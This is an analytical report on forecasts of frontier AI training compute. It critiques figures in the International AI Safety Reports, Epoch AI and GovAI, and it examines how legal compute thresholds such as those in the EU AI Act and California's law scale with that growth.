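| Full report, January 2025 | Recent trends continue | Roughly 100x by the end of 2026, 10,000x by 2030 | One reference for the multiples, Epoch AI's 2024 study for feasibility | "Likely feasible", but "not guaranteed" |
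| 2026 edition, key points | None | Could grow 125-fold by 2030 without hitting hard limits | "Forecasts" | Not stated |
| 2026 edition, main text | Growth of 5x a year continues until 2030 | Roughly 3,000x today's largest models | Epoch AI's dashboard, and Sevilla and Roldán | Experts disagree |
| 2026 edition, technical supplement | Existing growth rates continue | 10,000x GPT-4 by 2030 | Epoch AI's 2024 study | Unknown, because it depends on investment |

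### The 2024 range

The interim report makes this claim twice. Its executive summary compares the models of late 2026 with the largest "published in 2023", while a later chapter compares them with the largest "currently published". The change makes little difference, since Google's Gemini Ultra, from December 2023, was still the largest known model in May 2024.

The report doesn't show how it got from 4x a year, the only growth rate it gives, to a range of 40x to 100x. The second half of the sentence forecasts that training methods will become 3x to 20x more efficient by the end of 2026, and elsewhere the report puts the yearly gain at 1.5x to 3x. Efficiency would take about 2.7 years to reach 3x at the slower rate or 20x at the faster one, so the forecast probably counts from about April 2024. Over that period, 40x to 100x means growth of 3.9x to 5.5x a year. The bottom of the range matches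 the reported rate, but the top needs faster growth, which the report doesn't explain.

The International AI Safety Reports gave no probability that the growth in training compute would continue. They listed shortages of data, chips, capital and electricity that might stop it, and noted that experts disagreed about how long rapid growth could last. They also gave some evidence that it could continue. Large technology companies had enough cash for training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger, and one cloud provider had just bought a data centre with 960 MW of power, enough for a run about 100 times the size of GPT-4's.

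The rate of 4x a year was an average since 2010, and the interim report acknowledges that there was too little data to tell whether growth had changed in the 2020s. The condition "if recent trends continue" therefore relied on the average of the past 14 years, not on a good measurement of the recent trend.

Summaries can also omit the condition. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, summarising the interim report for its clients, wrote that some models "will be trained using 40x to 100x the computation" of the largest published ones, without an "if" or a date. It put "by the end of 2026" in the preceding sentence, which is about developers betting on scaling.

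### The 2025 figures and their source

The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 replaced the range with its top value, "roughly 100x", but kept the growth rate at 4x a year. The multiple depends on the starting point, since growth at that rate gives 64x over three years from Gemini Ultra and about 190x over 3.8 years from GPT-4's release in March 2023. The report used both starting points, 2023's largest models in the summary and GPT-4 in the main text. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini Ultra used 2.5 times as much compute as GPT-4, so "10,000x by 2030" means 5 × 10^29 FLOP in the summary and 2 × 10^29 in the main text. Only the main text's figure matches the one in Epoch AI's 2024 feasibility study.

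The 2025 report distinguished what developers could do from what they will do more clearly than its source, Epoch AI. It repeated Epoch AI's judgement that growth on this scale was "likely feasible", but added that such growth depended on investment and policy decisions, and warned that the economic returns might not justify the expense.

However, the report left out some of the detail. On chips, it said that developers could train a model with 100,000 times GPT-4's compute by 2030, well above the 10,000x on the trend line. Epoch AI's range for chips was about 5,000x to 250,000x, but the report omitted the low end, which is only half of what the trend requires.

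They also wrote that the largest training runs in 2030 "will need" 1 to 5 gigawatts of power. Epoch AI had estimated that a single campus could supply 1 to 5 GW and that the need would be 6 GW, so the writers may have mistaken supply for demand. The 2026 edition raises the need to 4 to 16 GW and estimates that the US can probably support runs of about 10 GW. Much of the new range is above 10 GW, yet both editions conclude that energy will probably not stop the growth of compute this decade.

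Two shorter updates came out in autumn 2025. *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (2025) covers new capabilities. In the foreword, Bengio attributes these to training techniques that let models reason step by step. *International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update* (2025) covers safeguards and risk management.

### Three multiples for 2030

The most prominent figure in the 2026 edition, in a box of key points, is 125-fold growth by 2030. The figure in the main text a few pages later is 3,000-fold by the same year. At 5x a year, compute grows 125-fold in three years and 3,125-fold in five, so Bengio and colleagues may have counted a different number of years for each figure. But a reader who sees only the box and counts five years to the end of 2030 will infer growth of 2.6x a year, about half the rate in the main text.

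It is also unclear which baseline the figures multiply. The 2026 edition puts the largest runs to date at more than 10^26 FLOP, while Epoch AI estimates 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4. The supplement's figure is a multiple of GPT-4's training compute, so it doesn't depend on which of these is used.

| Claim for 2030 | Starting from 10^26 FLOP | Starting from Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 125x today's largest | 1.3 × 10^28 | 6.3 × 10^28 |
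| 3,000x today's largest | 3 × 10^29 | 1.5 × 10^30 |
| 10,000x GPT-4 | 2 × 10^29 | 2 × 10^29 |

The difference matters because Bengio and colleagues also wrote that growth "at current rates" is technically feasible until around 2030, relying mainly on the 2024 study. That study's trend line ended at 2 × 10^29 FLOP. Growth of 3,000x from Grok 4 would end more than seven times higher, which is more than Epoch AI thought a single campus could power. The study may support the 125-fold figure, but it doesn't support 3,000-fold growth from Grok 4. The 3,000x figure also has no range around it, although Epoch AI's interval of 4x to 6x a year for past growth would give about 1,000x to 7,800x after five years.

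The word "forecasts" in the key points is also too strong. The works cited in the main text are a dashboard of past growth, a trend analysis that Sevilla and Roldán offered as a baseline, and a feasibility study. None gives a probability that compute will reach a particular level. The rest of the sentence, that compute "could grow" without hitting hard limits, is a feasibility estimate and would have been accurate on its own.

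Similarly, the key points say training methods "are also projected to" become two to six times more efficient each year, but in the main text that range is the uncertainty around an estimate of past progress, with a central value of 3x. Bengio and colleagues then calculate that, at the upper bound, developers could match a given capability with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. Over four years, that corresponds to roughly 2x or 3x a year, whereas 6x a year would cut the requirement about 1,300-fold. A regulator who relied on their figures could greatly underestimate how quickly a compute threshold would go out of date in the worst case.

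The 2026 edition is more open than its predecessors about what could break the trend. Compute for a leading training run already costs about $500 million, and Bengio and colleagues expect $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. They write that if revenue disappoints, companies may sharply cut spending, which would substantially slow the fivefold growth. They say nobody knows whether investment will continue at this level.

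### Four paths to 2030

Bengio and colleagues also set out four scenarios from *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, which Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In the International AI Safety Report they look like this:

| Scenario | What happens to compute | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
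| Progress stalls | Larger runs bring diminishing returns, or compute or money runs short | Quick at tasks that take people hours, but unreliable | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Investors see lower returns, and shortages limit growth | Useful assistants | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Growth meets no substantial limit before 2030 | Expert collaborators that can do month-long tasks | Moore's law |
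| Progress accelerates | Growth continues or speeds up, along with breakthroughs in algorithms | As good as people or better at cognitive work | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

This improves on a single trend line. The 2024 and 2025 reports gave readers who doubted that trends would continue no alternative figure to plan with. Here, two scenarios describe the trend ending, each with causes an official could watch for, such as falling investment. The historical comparisons also help, because aircraft speeds and antibiotics improved quickly for decades before levelling off.

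But the scenarios describe capabilities, which don't correspond closely to compute. Progress could stall even as training runs grow, if larger runs stop producing better models, and it could continue without larger runs if algorithms improve fast enough. An official who wants to know how many models will cross a compute threshold needs compute figures, which the scenarios don't include as Bengio and colleagues present them.

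The four scenarios have no probabilities either. All are described as "plausible", though they range from stagnation to systems better than people at cognitive work, and Bengio and colleagues report little expert consensus on which is most likely. The UK government takes the same approach in GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, which warns that its scenarios "are not predictions" and that the future may mix elements of several. Scenarios without probabilities suit a department testing whether a policy would work in very different futures, but they are less helpful for setting a budget, which requires deciding how much weight to give each future.

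A report can give probabilities even when experts disagree. The 2026 edition describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the probability that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. The median answer was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among generalists with strong records, and that disagreement is informative. Bengio and colleagues give no such probabilities for training compute, which is far easier to define than "progress".

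### Has anyone trained a model 40 times larger?

The claim about the end of 2026 is now almost due. "The most compute-intensive models published in 2023" most naturally means Gemini Ultra, though other baselines are possible. The interim report names Inflection-2, by the start-up Inflection AI, as the largest model with a publicly reported compute budget. In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, and the results of comparing it with each baseline are very different:

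| Baseline | Compute (FLOP) | 40x to 100x (FLOP) | Grok 4 compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection-2 | 1 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 to 1 × 10^27 | 50x |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^27 | 25x |
| Gemini Ultra | 5 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^27 to 5 × 10^27 | 10x |

The claim came true in July 2025 if growth is measured from Inflection-2. If it is measured from GPT-4, Grok 4 falls short by a factor of 1.6, well within the error of the estimates. On the natural reading, the largest known run needs to be four times larger to reach the bottom of the range and ten times larger to reach the top. The 2025 report's "roughly 100x" is harder to reach, because Grok 4 is a factor of four short of it even when measured from GPT-4.

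Developers had enough hardware to train a model with more compute than Grok 4. Epoch AI's dashboard for November 2026 puts the largest data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, that site could repeat Grok 4's training in about ten days, reach 2 × 10^27 FLOP in 39 days and reach 5 × 10^27 in 96. Even Meta's Prometheus, at its size in May, could have reached 2 × 10^27 in under three months. With this much new hardware, it would be surprising if nobody had trained anything larger than Grok 4. It is hard to tell how much larger, because companies also need these chips to serve customers and run experiments.

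Few developers publish enough to settle the question, so estimators now have to rely on indirect evidence, as Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP shows. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI starts from company comments that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" and derives a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, a factor of nine. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4 involves more guesses. It starts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, supposes that Anthropic scaled it up to make Sonnet 4, reasons that Opus 4 must be larger still, and arrives at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which it labels "speculative". ByteDance's Doubao-pro has a "high-precision" estimate because Epoch AI could use the number of parameters and the amount of data.

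When even this sort of reasoning is impossible, a model has no compute estimate. Epoch AI notes that its model counts cover only publicly announced models whose compute it can estimate. The "largest known run" is therefore the largest among such models, and an undisclosed larger run would not change the record.

A few years ago, a company's newest flagship model was probably also its largest. But OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier in 2025, and still scored higher on a range of tests, including one of PhD-level science questions. Bengio and colleagues cite an Epoch AI analysis for this, whose title adds that GPT-6 "probably won't" use less. They also mention that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 even though it had improved about as much as its size would suggest.

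Size wasn't an obvious advantage for xAI either. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but testers did not find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements. A company that can get similar results with a smaller training run has good reason to use its chips for something else, at least for a while.

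**What counts as training.** Developers first train a model on a huge body of text (pre-training) and then refine it (post-training). In early 2025, including post-training hardly changed a count of training compute. The 2025 report cites a review of 16 ways of improving a finished model, which generally needed less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training. But reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 learn from long chains of thought that they generate themselves, and according to the report, this takes significantly more compute during training.

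The reports differ on which compute grows 4x a year. The interim report gives that rate for compute "for training", while the 2025 report gives it for "pre-training" and then uses it to project "training compute". If post-training is now a large part of the total, a developer could pass 2 × 10^27 FLOP when post-training is counted but not when only pre-training is.

Self-generated training data also raises again the question of whether AlphaGo Zero belongs in the trend, since it used most of its compute to generate such data. Reasoning models now learn in a similar way from mathematics and programming problems. Anyone who counts the compute used to generate data for a 2026 model needs a reason to exclude it for AlphaGo Zero, which dates from 2017.

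Most estimates of a model's training compute leave out the experiments that help determine how well the final run goes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how much compute five leading developers devote to research, training and serving users. These may be a better guide to the growth of AI development than the size of the largest single run, though they can't settle claims about individual models.

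### A 5x average and an old record

Epoch AI's November dashboard still shows training compute growing 5x a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run at the end of 2026 should use about ten times as much compute as Grok 4, yet a year after Grok 4's release no known run had exceeded it. The growth rate and the lack of a new record can both be correct, because a single year has little effect on an average over nearly seven years.

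Suppose compute grew 5x a year from January 2020 to July 2025 and then stopped growing. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced models up to November 2026 would still show growth of about 4.2x a year, inside Epoch AI's 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Growth looks much slower over shorter periods. If Grok 4 still holds the record on 31 December, the record will have grown 3.1x a year since GPT-3, 2.1x a year since Gemini Ultra, and not at all in the last 17 months.

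Missing data would hide a slowdown or an acceleration even better. If the newest models have no compute estimates, they drop out of the fit, and the trend line describes only older models. The dashboard's figures suggest that this has happened. Total growth since 2020 is listed as about 10,000x, but growth of 5x a year from January 2020 to November 2026 would be about 61,000x. Either growth over the whole period averaged closer to 3.8x a year, or the data effectively stop in about September 2025, shortly after Grok 4. The second explanation seems more likely because developers now publish so little.

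The claim of 5x annual growth is well supported up to mid-2025. After that, there is too little public evidence to show whether the trend has continued, and the indirect evidence is mixed. The largest data centres have kept growing quickly, but the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023. At that rate, training runs can keep growing 5x a year only if they use a larger share of the chips or last longer.

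### If the claim turns out to be wrong

The interim report's claim can't be fully checked on 31 December 2026, because it covers models trained by then, which developers may not release until well into 2027. If good data eventually show that the largest training run of 2026 used only 10 times as much compute as Gemini Ultra, whether the claim was false will depend on what "recent trends" meant.

The writers most likely meant the growth in training compute itself, since 4x a year is among the trends they listed. If so, the sentence is an extrapolation, and growth of only 10x would mean that its condition had failed, not that the sentence was false. Nor would the writers deserve credit if growth fell between 40x and 100x, because that range follows arithmetically from 4x a year for about three years.

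A reader could also take "recent trends" to mean the forces behind the growth, such as rising investment and better chips. The sentence would then be a projection that can fail, and a miss would count against it because those forces clearly did continue. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues judged that developments had been "largely" consistent with the rapid progress described a year earlier, and pointed to hundreds of billions of dollars in new data centre investment. If the money and chips arrived and the largest training run still fell short, then investment affected the size of that run less than the writers had assumed, and developers would have put the extra chips to other uses.

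A missed forecast, on either reading, wouldn't show that such a run was impossible, since the data centres to carry it out exist. It wouldn't show that AI progress had slowed, because GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5 with less compute. It also wouldn't prove that the long-run trend was over, since growth resumed after AlphaGo Zero's record had stood for more than two years.

Officials who used 40x to 100x as a planning figure would have prepared for models at least four times larger than any that existed.

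## Legal compute thresholds and forecasts of how many models they cover

An official who enforces a compute threshold needs to know how many models exceed it. That number depends on what the whole field is training, so it can't be worked out from the growth rate of the largest run alone. Two studies from spring 2025 estimated how many models would exceed 10^26 FLOP, a threshold that several American rules have used, by the end of 2026. Their central estimates were 24 and about 30. Public data on recent models are now too sparse to check either estimate.

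### What the laws say about growth

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. On 27 July 2026, the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* still set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. The article requires the European Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art.

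Neither the article nor the explanatory text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* gives a growth rate for training compute. In the recital, lawmakers called the figure an "initial threshold" that should change with technology, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware, but they didn't say whether it should rise or fall. Heim and Koessler (2024) show in *Training Compute Thresholds* that it could do either. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while cheaper chips are a reason to raise it because they bring smaller developers above it, though a regulator who raises it accepts more risk.

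The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, states more clearly that the threshold should continue to "single out the most advanced models". The Commission writes that it "may" update the figure, whereas the Act says "shall". Heim and Koessler read the Act the same way, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models and gives no date for the comparison.

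On that reading, the threshold is already out of date. When negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, the largest known model, Gemini Ultra, had used five times the threshold, and Grok 4 has since used 50 times. To restore the original ratio, the Commission would have to raise the threshold to 10^26, then raise it tenfold every 17 months if compute kept growing 5x a year.

Most American rules have used a training threshold of 10^26 operations. President Biden set it in an executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Framework, an export-control rule issued in Biden's last days in office, used the same figure until the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, also uses it.

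| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Power to revise it | Largest known model at the time ÷ threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10^26 (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | Commerce Secretary updates it regularly, "as needed" | 0.2 |
| EU AI Act, agreed December 2023 | 10^25 | Commission amends it "when necessary" | 5 |
| AI Diffusion Framework, January 2025 | 10^26 | Bureau of Industry and Security can change it | 0.5 |
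| California's act, in force January 2026 | 10^26 | State agency recommends changes each year from 2027 | 5 |

In 2023, 10^26 was about five times the compute of the largest known model, but by the time California's law took effect, it was a fifth of the largest known model's compute. Heim and Koessler note that the order's threshold was meant for future models. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported crossing it. The first model above it in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models* had projected a slightly earlier crossing, during 2024, by extrapolating growth of 4x a year in the compute of the largest models.

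### What a fixed number implies

A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year as long as training compute keeps growing. Anyone who sets the threshold and hires staff to enforce it is therefore assuming some growth rate, whether or not the law states one.

A simple model shows how much depends on that rate. Suppose that each year developers release n new models in every tenfold band of compute: n with between a tenth of the largest model's compute and all of it, another n with between a hundredth and a tenth, and so on. If the largest model uses F operations and the threshold is T, then

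new models above the threshold each year = n × log₁₀(F / T)

If each tenfold range of training compute contains 15 new models a year, and the largest model uses ten times the threshold, the law covers 15 new models a year. If the largest model's compute grows 5x a year, its base-10 logarithm rises by 0.7 each year, and after three years the law covers 46 new models a year. At 2.2x a year, it covers 30. A regulator with enough staff for 15 can keep up only if growth stops or someone raises the threshold in time.

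The number of models above a compute threshold can grow quickly, as Epoch AI's counts for a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP show. In 2020, only two models had used more than that amount. Developers released more than 40 such models in 2023, and by May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 in total.

### The GovAI forecast

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will be above each threshold up to the end of 2028. They did the work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation. They used 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models, and left out 2024 because the entries for that year looked incomplete. Their method has five steps:

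1. Project all the compute used for AI, including running models for customers, with growth of about 4.1x a year.
2. Assign 40% of it to training models that developers release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
3. Set the size of each year's largest model at between 5% and 50% of that year's training compute.
4. Divide the training compute among models of different sizes in the same pattern as in the past. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of Gemini Ultra took 90% of the compute, and those in the next tenfold band took 8.6%.
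5. Draw models at random from each band until its compute runs out, count those above each threshold, and repeat the whole process 1,000 times.

The forecast for the end of 2028 is 103 to 306 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (median 165) and 45 to 148 trained with more than 10^26 FLOP (median 81). Both ranges are 90% intervals.

**The growth rate.** The figure of 4.1x is a compromise between two sources. Total training compute in the database had grown 6.3x a year, while the compute forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, had 3.4x. Kumar and Manning gave the lower rate three times the weight because the analysis behind it was more detailed:

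0.25 × 6.3 + 0.75 × 3.4 ≈ 4.1

They call this weighting subjective and publish results for three others. These are the medians for the end of 2028:

| Weight on 6.3x | Resulting growth per year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.7x | 150 | 64 | 15 |
| 25% (their choice) | 4.1x | 165 | 81 | 27 |
| 33% | 4.4x | 178 | 87 | 30 |
| 50% | 4.9x | 195 | 101 | 41 |

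From the first row to the last, the number of models covered rises by 30% at the 10^25 threshold but nearly triples at 10^27. A legislature that sets a high threshold to cover only a few models therefore needs a better estimate of growth than one that sets a low threshold.

The reported intervals allow for less uncertainty about growth than this table does. Kumar and Manning's simulations drew growth rates with a mean of 4.1x and a standard deviation of 0.5, so 90% of the draws fall between about 3.3x and 4.9x. The historical rate of 6.3x is more than four standard deviations above the mean, so the simulations almost never include it. A rate that deserves a quarter of the weight should be represented in the range, even though that weight isn't the same as a 25% probability.

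*AI 2027* forecasts that the share of compute used for training will fall to 20% by the end of 2027. Kumar and Manning thought this fall was too fast and used 30% for 2028. They also expected more companies to train models near the frontier, so for future years they assumed that the largest model was more likely to have a small share than a large one. If all shares from 5% to 50% are instead equally likely, as they assumed for past years, the median count for the 10^25 threshold falls from 165 to 137. This changes the median more than cutting the weight on the 6.3x growth rate from 25% to 10% does.

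Kumar and Manning ran their method for 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell inside its 90% interval. They regard this as considerable evidence that the future intervals will hold too. But they had taken the method's settings from data that included those four years, so large misses were unlikely. Some intervals were also very wide. For models above 10^23 FLOP at the end of 2023, the interval was 36 to 128 and the true count was 54. The 2024 comparison is a better test because they hadn't fitted the method to that year. The method gave 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI had found 24. However, Kumar and Manning had set the year's largest model to the known size of GPT-4o, so the comparison tested how compute is divided among models, not how fast it grows.

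"Forecast" is mostly a fair label for this work, because Kumar and Manning asked at each step what was likely to happen and attached probabilities to the answer. However, they also write that Epoch AI's database misses some models and that their medians are therefore probably too low, so the medians aren't quite what they expect. The method also doesn't account for developers who keep a model just below a threshold to avoid the rules. The work is best read as a forecast of how many models the database will contain.

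### Epoch AI's projection

A month later came Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which uses the same database and runs to 2030. Here the calculation starts from the largest training run. Its compute depends on the cost of the cluster, the performance that a dollar buys and the length of the run. Epoch AI then projected how many notable models developers would release each year, and spread them below the largest one in the pattern seen since 2010. Three of the inputs differ between scenarios:

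| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, models with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

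In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters they are already building, find the results disappointing and stop increasing their spending. In the aggressive one, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy.

Epoch AI revised two of the scenarios after deciding that training all the projected models would take too much electricity in 2030. In the median scenario, these models together use about five times as much compute as the largest one. Epoch AI cut the cost of the largest cluster by a third in the median scenario, from about $300 billion, and by half in the aggressive scenario, from $2 trillion. After these cuts, training needs about 50 GW in the median scenario, half of what Epoch AI expected to be available for all AI worldwide. The aggressive scenario still needs about 700 GW, which Epoch AI calls plausible but unlikely.

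Spending grows more slowly in the median scenario than it has in the past, although Epoch AI describes the scenario as a simple extrapolation. Epoch AI estimates that spending has grown about 3x a year and starts from $3 billion at the beginning of 2025. At that rate, spending would pass $200 billion before the end of 2028 and reach about $730 billion at the start of 2030. Reaching only $200 billion by then, as the scenario does, requires growth of about 2.3x a year. Combined with Epoch AI's median figures for chips (1.3x) and training time (1.13x), that gives compute growth of about 3.4x a year, well below the 4.6x trend that the scenario is supposed to continue.

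On 24 March 2025, Epoch AI asked 13 of its staff to forecast investment in the largest training run in 2028 and the number of models near the largest in 2027. Each person gave a median and a range from the 10th to the 90th percentile. The scenarios' inputs roughly match the average answers, which Epoch AI takes as a sign that the scenarios agree with its researchers' judgement. They may well agree, but the staff work with the same data every day, so their forecasts are not an independent check.

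An earlier staff forecast influenced the projection more directly, by helping to set one of its assumptions. In July 2024, staff members' 90th-percentile estimates of the number of models above 10^26 by 2026 averaged 25. For its aggressive scenario, Epoch AI assumed that 18% of notable models would be near the frontier, mainly to make the result consistent with that average.

"Projection" suits the conservative and aggressive scenarios, which follow from stated assumptions and have no probabilities. It fits the median scenario less well, because that one is a forecast. Epoch AI calls the result "our median prediction", and writes of growth in investment that "we expect the trend can and will continue until 2030", but doesn't say how likely it thinks the forecast is. The 80% bands on the charts cover only uncertainty about chips, the length of runs and the spread of model sizes, so they don't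 show how likely the total for 2030 is to fall between 61 and 528.

Epoch AI varied one input at a time and found that, by 2030, investment affects the number of models above 10^26 less than the total number of models and the spread of compute among them do. This is true even though the investment scenarios differ by a far larger factor than the scenarios for the total number of models. The reason is that most models above 10^26 will by then be well below the frontier, and the count depends directly on the total number of models but only on the logarithm of compute, as in the formula above. Using the spread of compute from a different year can change the count by up to a factor of two.

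Epoch AI also tested the method using only older data, a stricter test than GovAI's. Its predictions of the number of new models in 2024 were off by an average of 5 across four thresholds when it used data up to 2022, and by 8.5 when it used data up to 2019. However, it tested a simpler version that extrapolated compute directly and left out investment, so the results are only weak evidence of how accurate the scenarios are.

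### Comparing the studies with the count

The two studies give these totals for models above 10^26 FLOP:

| Start of | Kumar and Manning: median (90% interval) | Epoch AI: median scenario (conservative to aggressive) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 7 (3 to 11) | 10 |
| 2027 | 24 (12 to 38) | About 30 (10 to 80) |
| 2028 | 47 (27 to 81) | About 80 |
| 2029 | 81 (45 to 148) | |
| 2030 | | 235 (61 to 528) |

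The GovAI and Epoch AI forecasts agree fairly well for the start of 2027, but for a year later, Epoch AI's central figure is at the very top of GovAI's range. The early agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate sources would be, because both studies use the same database and a gap in it would affect both.

Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP runs to mid-2025 and has 33 entries. Epoch AI names another 22 models that are probably below the threshold but might be above it. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts were 23 models by the end of 2024 and 45 by the end of 2025. The midpoint is 34, so the forecast was on course at least for the first half of 2025.

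There is less evidence for the 10^26 threshold. The list has two models with estimates above it, Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. It is doubtful that Claude Opus 4 exceeds the threshold, because Epoch AI's range for it starts at 5 × 10^25. Grok 4 followed in July 2025, bringing the count to three. That matches the bottom of GovAI's forecast range for the whole year and is well below Epoch AI's forecast of 10, though five months of the year remained.

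For the end of 2026, the GovAI forecast was 77 models above 10^25 operations, and the figure for models above 10^26 was 24 or about 30. Hardware would not have stopped developers from reaching these numbers, since the Colossus 2 data centre could do 10^26 operations in about two days. But too few developers publish the details needed to tell whether a model is above a threshold. Only 9 of the 33 entries on Epoch AI's list have high-precision estimates, and 8 have no numerical estimate. Epoch AI included OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for example, because it performs better than GPT-4.5 and OpenAI had plenty of hardware.

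What counts as one model also differs between the list, the studies and the law:

- The projection counts training runs, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. The list has separate entries for OpenAI's o1 and o3, although Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI probably built them on an existing large model.
- The list includes three video generators. Kumar and Manning point out that these may not be general-purpose models under the AI Act.
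- The Act applies only to models available in the EU, which may exclude some of the Chinese models on the list.
- EU guidelines treat a modified model as a new one if the modification took more than a third of the original compute. Companies that adapt other developers' models could therefore add to the legal count, and neither study includes them.
- Recital 111 adds together the compute for pre-training, synthetic data and fine-tuning. An estimate based on a model's parameters and its pre-training text leaves out the last two.

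The Commission should soon know more than any outside estimator about how many models meet the threshold. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52*, developers must notify it within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they will. They normally learn this early. The Act's recitals assume that developers allocate compute before training starts, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. Under a paragraph quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, the Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, though it may have to withhold confidential details. The list would not settle whether the two studies were right, because it would contain the models that the law covers rather than those in Epoch AI's database.

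The legal count is the one that matters for staffing. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people just before it gained the power to demand access to models in August 2026. If every model in GovAI's median forecast fell under the Act, there would be about two models per person at the end of 2026 and between four and five at the end of 2028, or more than eight at the top of the 90% interval. The unit would not need to examine old models as closely as new ones, but the forecast number of new models above 10^25 also rises, from 32 in 2026 to 48 in 2028.

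### Thresholds relative to the largest model

A law could instead cover every model whose training compute is within a certain distance of the largest model's. Kumar and Manning call this a frontier-connected threshold. In their example, a regulator identifies the largest existing model at the start of each quarter, and the rules apply to any model trained in the next three months with at least a tenth of that model's compute.

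They expect such a rule to cover about the same number of models every year:

| Distance from the largest model | Median number of new models a year, 2025–2028 |
|---|---|
| Within a factor of 3.2 | 6 to 8 |
| Within a factor of 10 | 14 to 16 |
| Within a factor of 32 | 20 to 24 |

The count is steady because total compute cancels out of the calculation. In the middle case of their method, each tenfold band gets ten times as much compute as the band below. Its models are also ten times larger, so every band has the same number of models. That number is

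models per band = ln(10) / s

where s is the largest model's share of all the compute used to train that year's models. If total compute doubles and s stays the same, each band has twice the compute but the models in it are twice as large, and the number does not change. The middle of Kumar and Manning's range for s, on a logarithmic scale, is about 16%. This gives 2.3 / 0.16, or about 14 models a year, close to their simulated medians.

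With a fixed threshold, growth of 4.1x a year moves the frontier up by 0.61 of a band each year, so the law should cover about nine more new models each year than the year before. The median forecasts for the 10^25 threshold follow this pattern, with 22 new models in 2025, then 32, 40 and 48 in the next three years. Growth of 5x would add about ten a year, and the difference would build up over time with a fixed threshold but disappear with a relative one.

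The remaining uncertainty is about the largest model's share of all training compute. The formula gives about 5 models within a factor of ten of the largest if that share is half, and 46 if it is a twentieth. Kumar and Manning's 90% intervals for individual years have lower bounds as low as 6 and upper bounds as high as 35. The actual counts for 2020 to 2023 were 7, 19, 16 and 11, so a regulator's workload could vary from year to year even though the median forecasts are steady.

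Growth can also affect concentration, because when the largest training runs stop growing, other developers catch up and more models come within a factor of ten of the largest. Something similar happens in the simulation for 2024, when the largest model, GPT-4o, used less compute than Gemini Ultra had in 2023. The median for 2024 is 31 models within that range, twice the level of later years.

A more serious drawback of a relative threshold is that one company's training run can change other companies' obligations. Before Grok-3, a threshold set at a tenth of the compute of the largest known model would have been 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Grok-3 would have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25 in February 2025, a level exceeded by only 6 of the 25 models with numerical estimates on Epoch AI's list. A new model trained with as much compute as GPT-4o would have been covered in January but exempt by spring, even though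 its risks had not changed.

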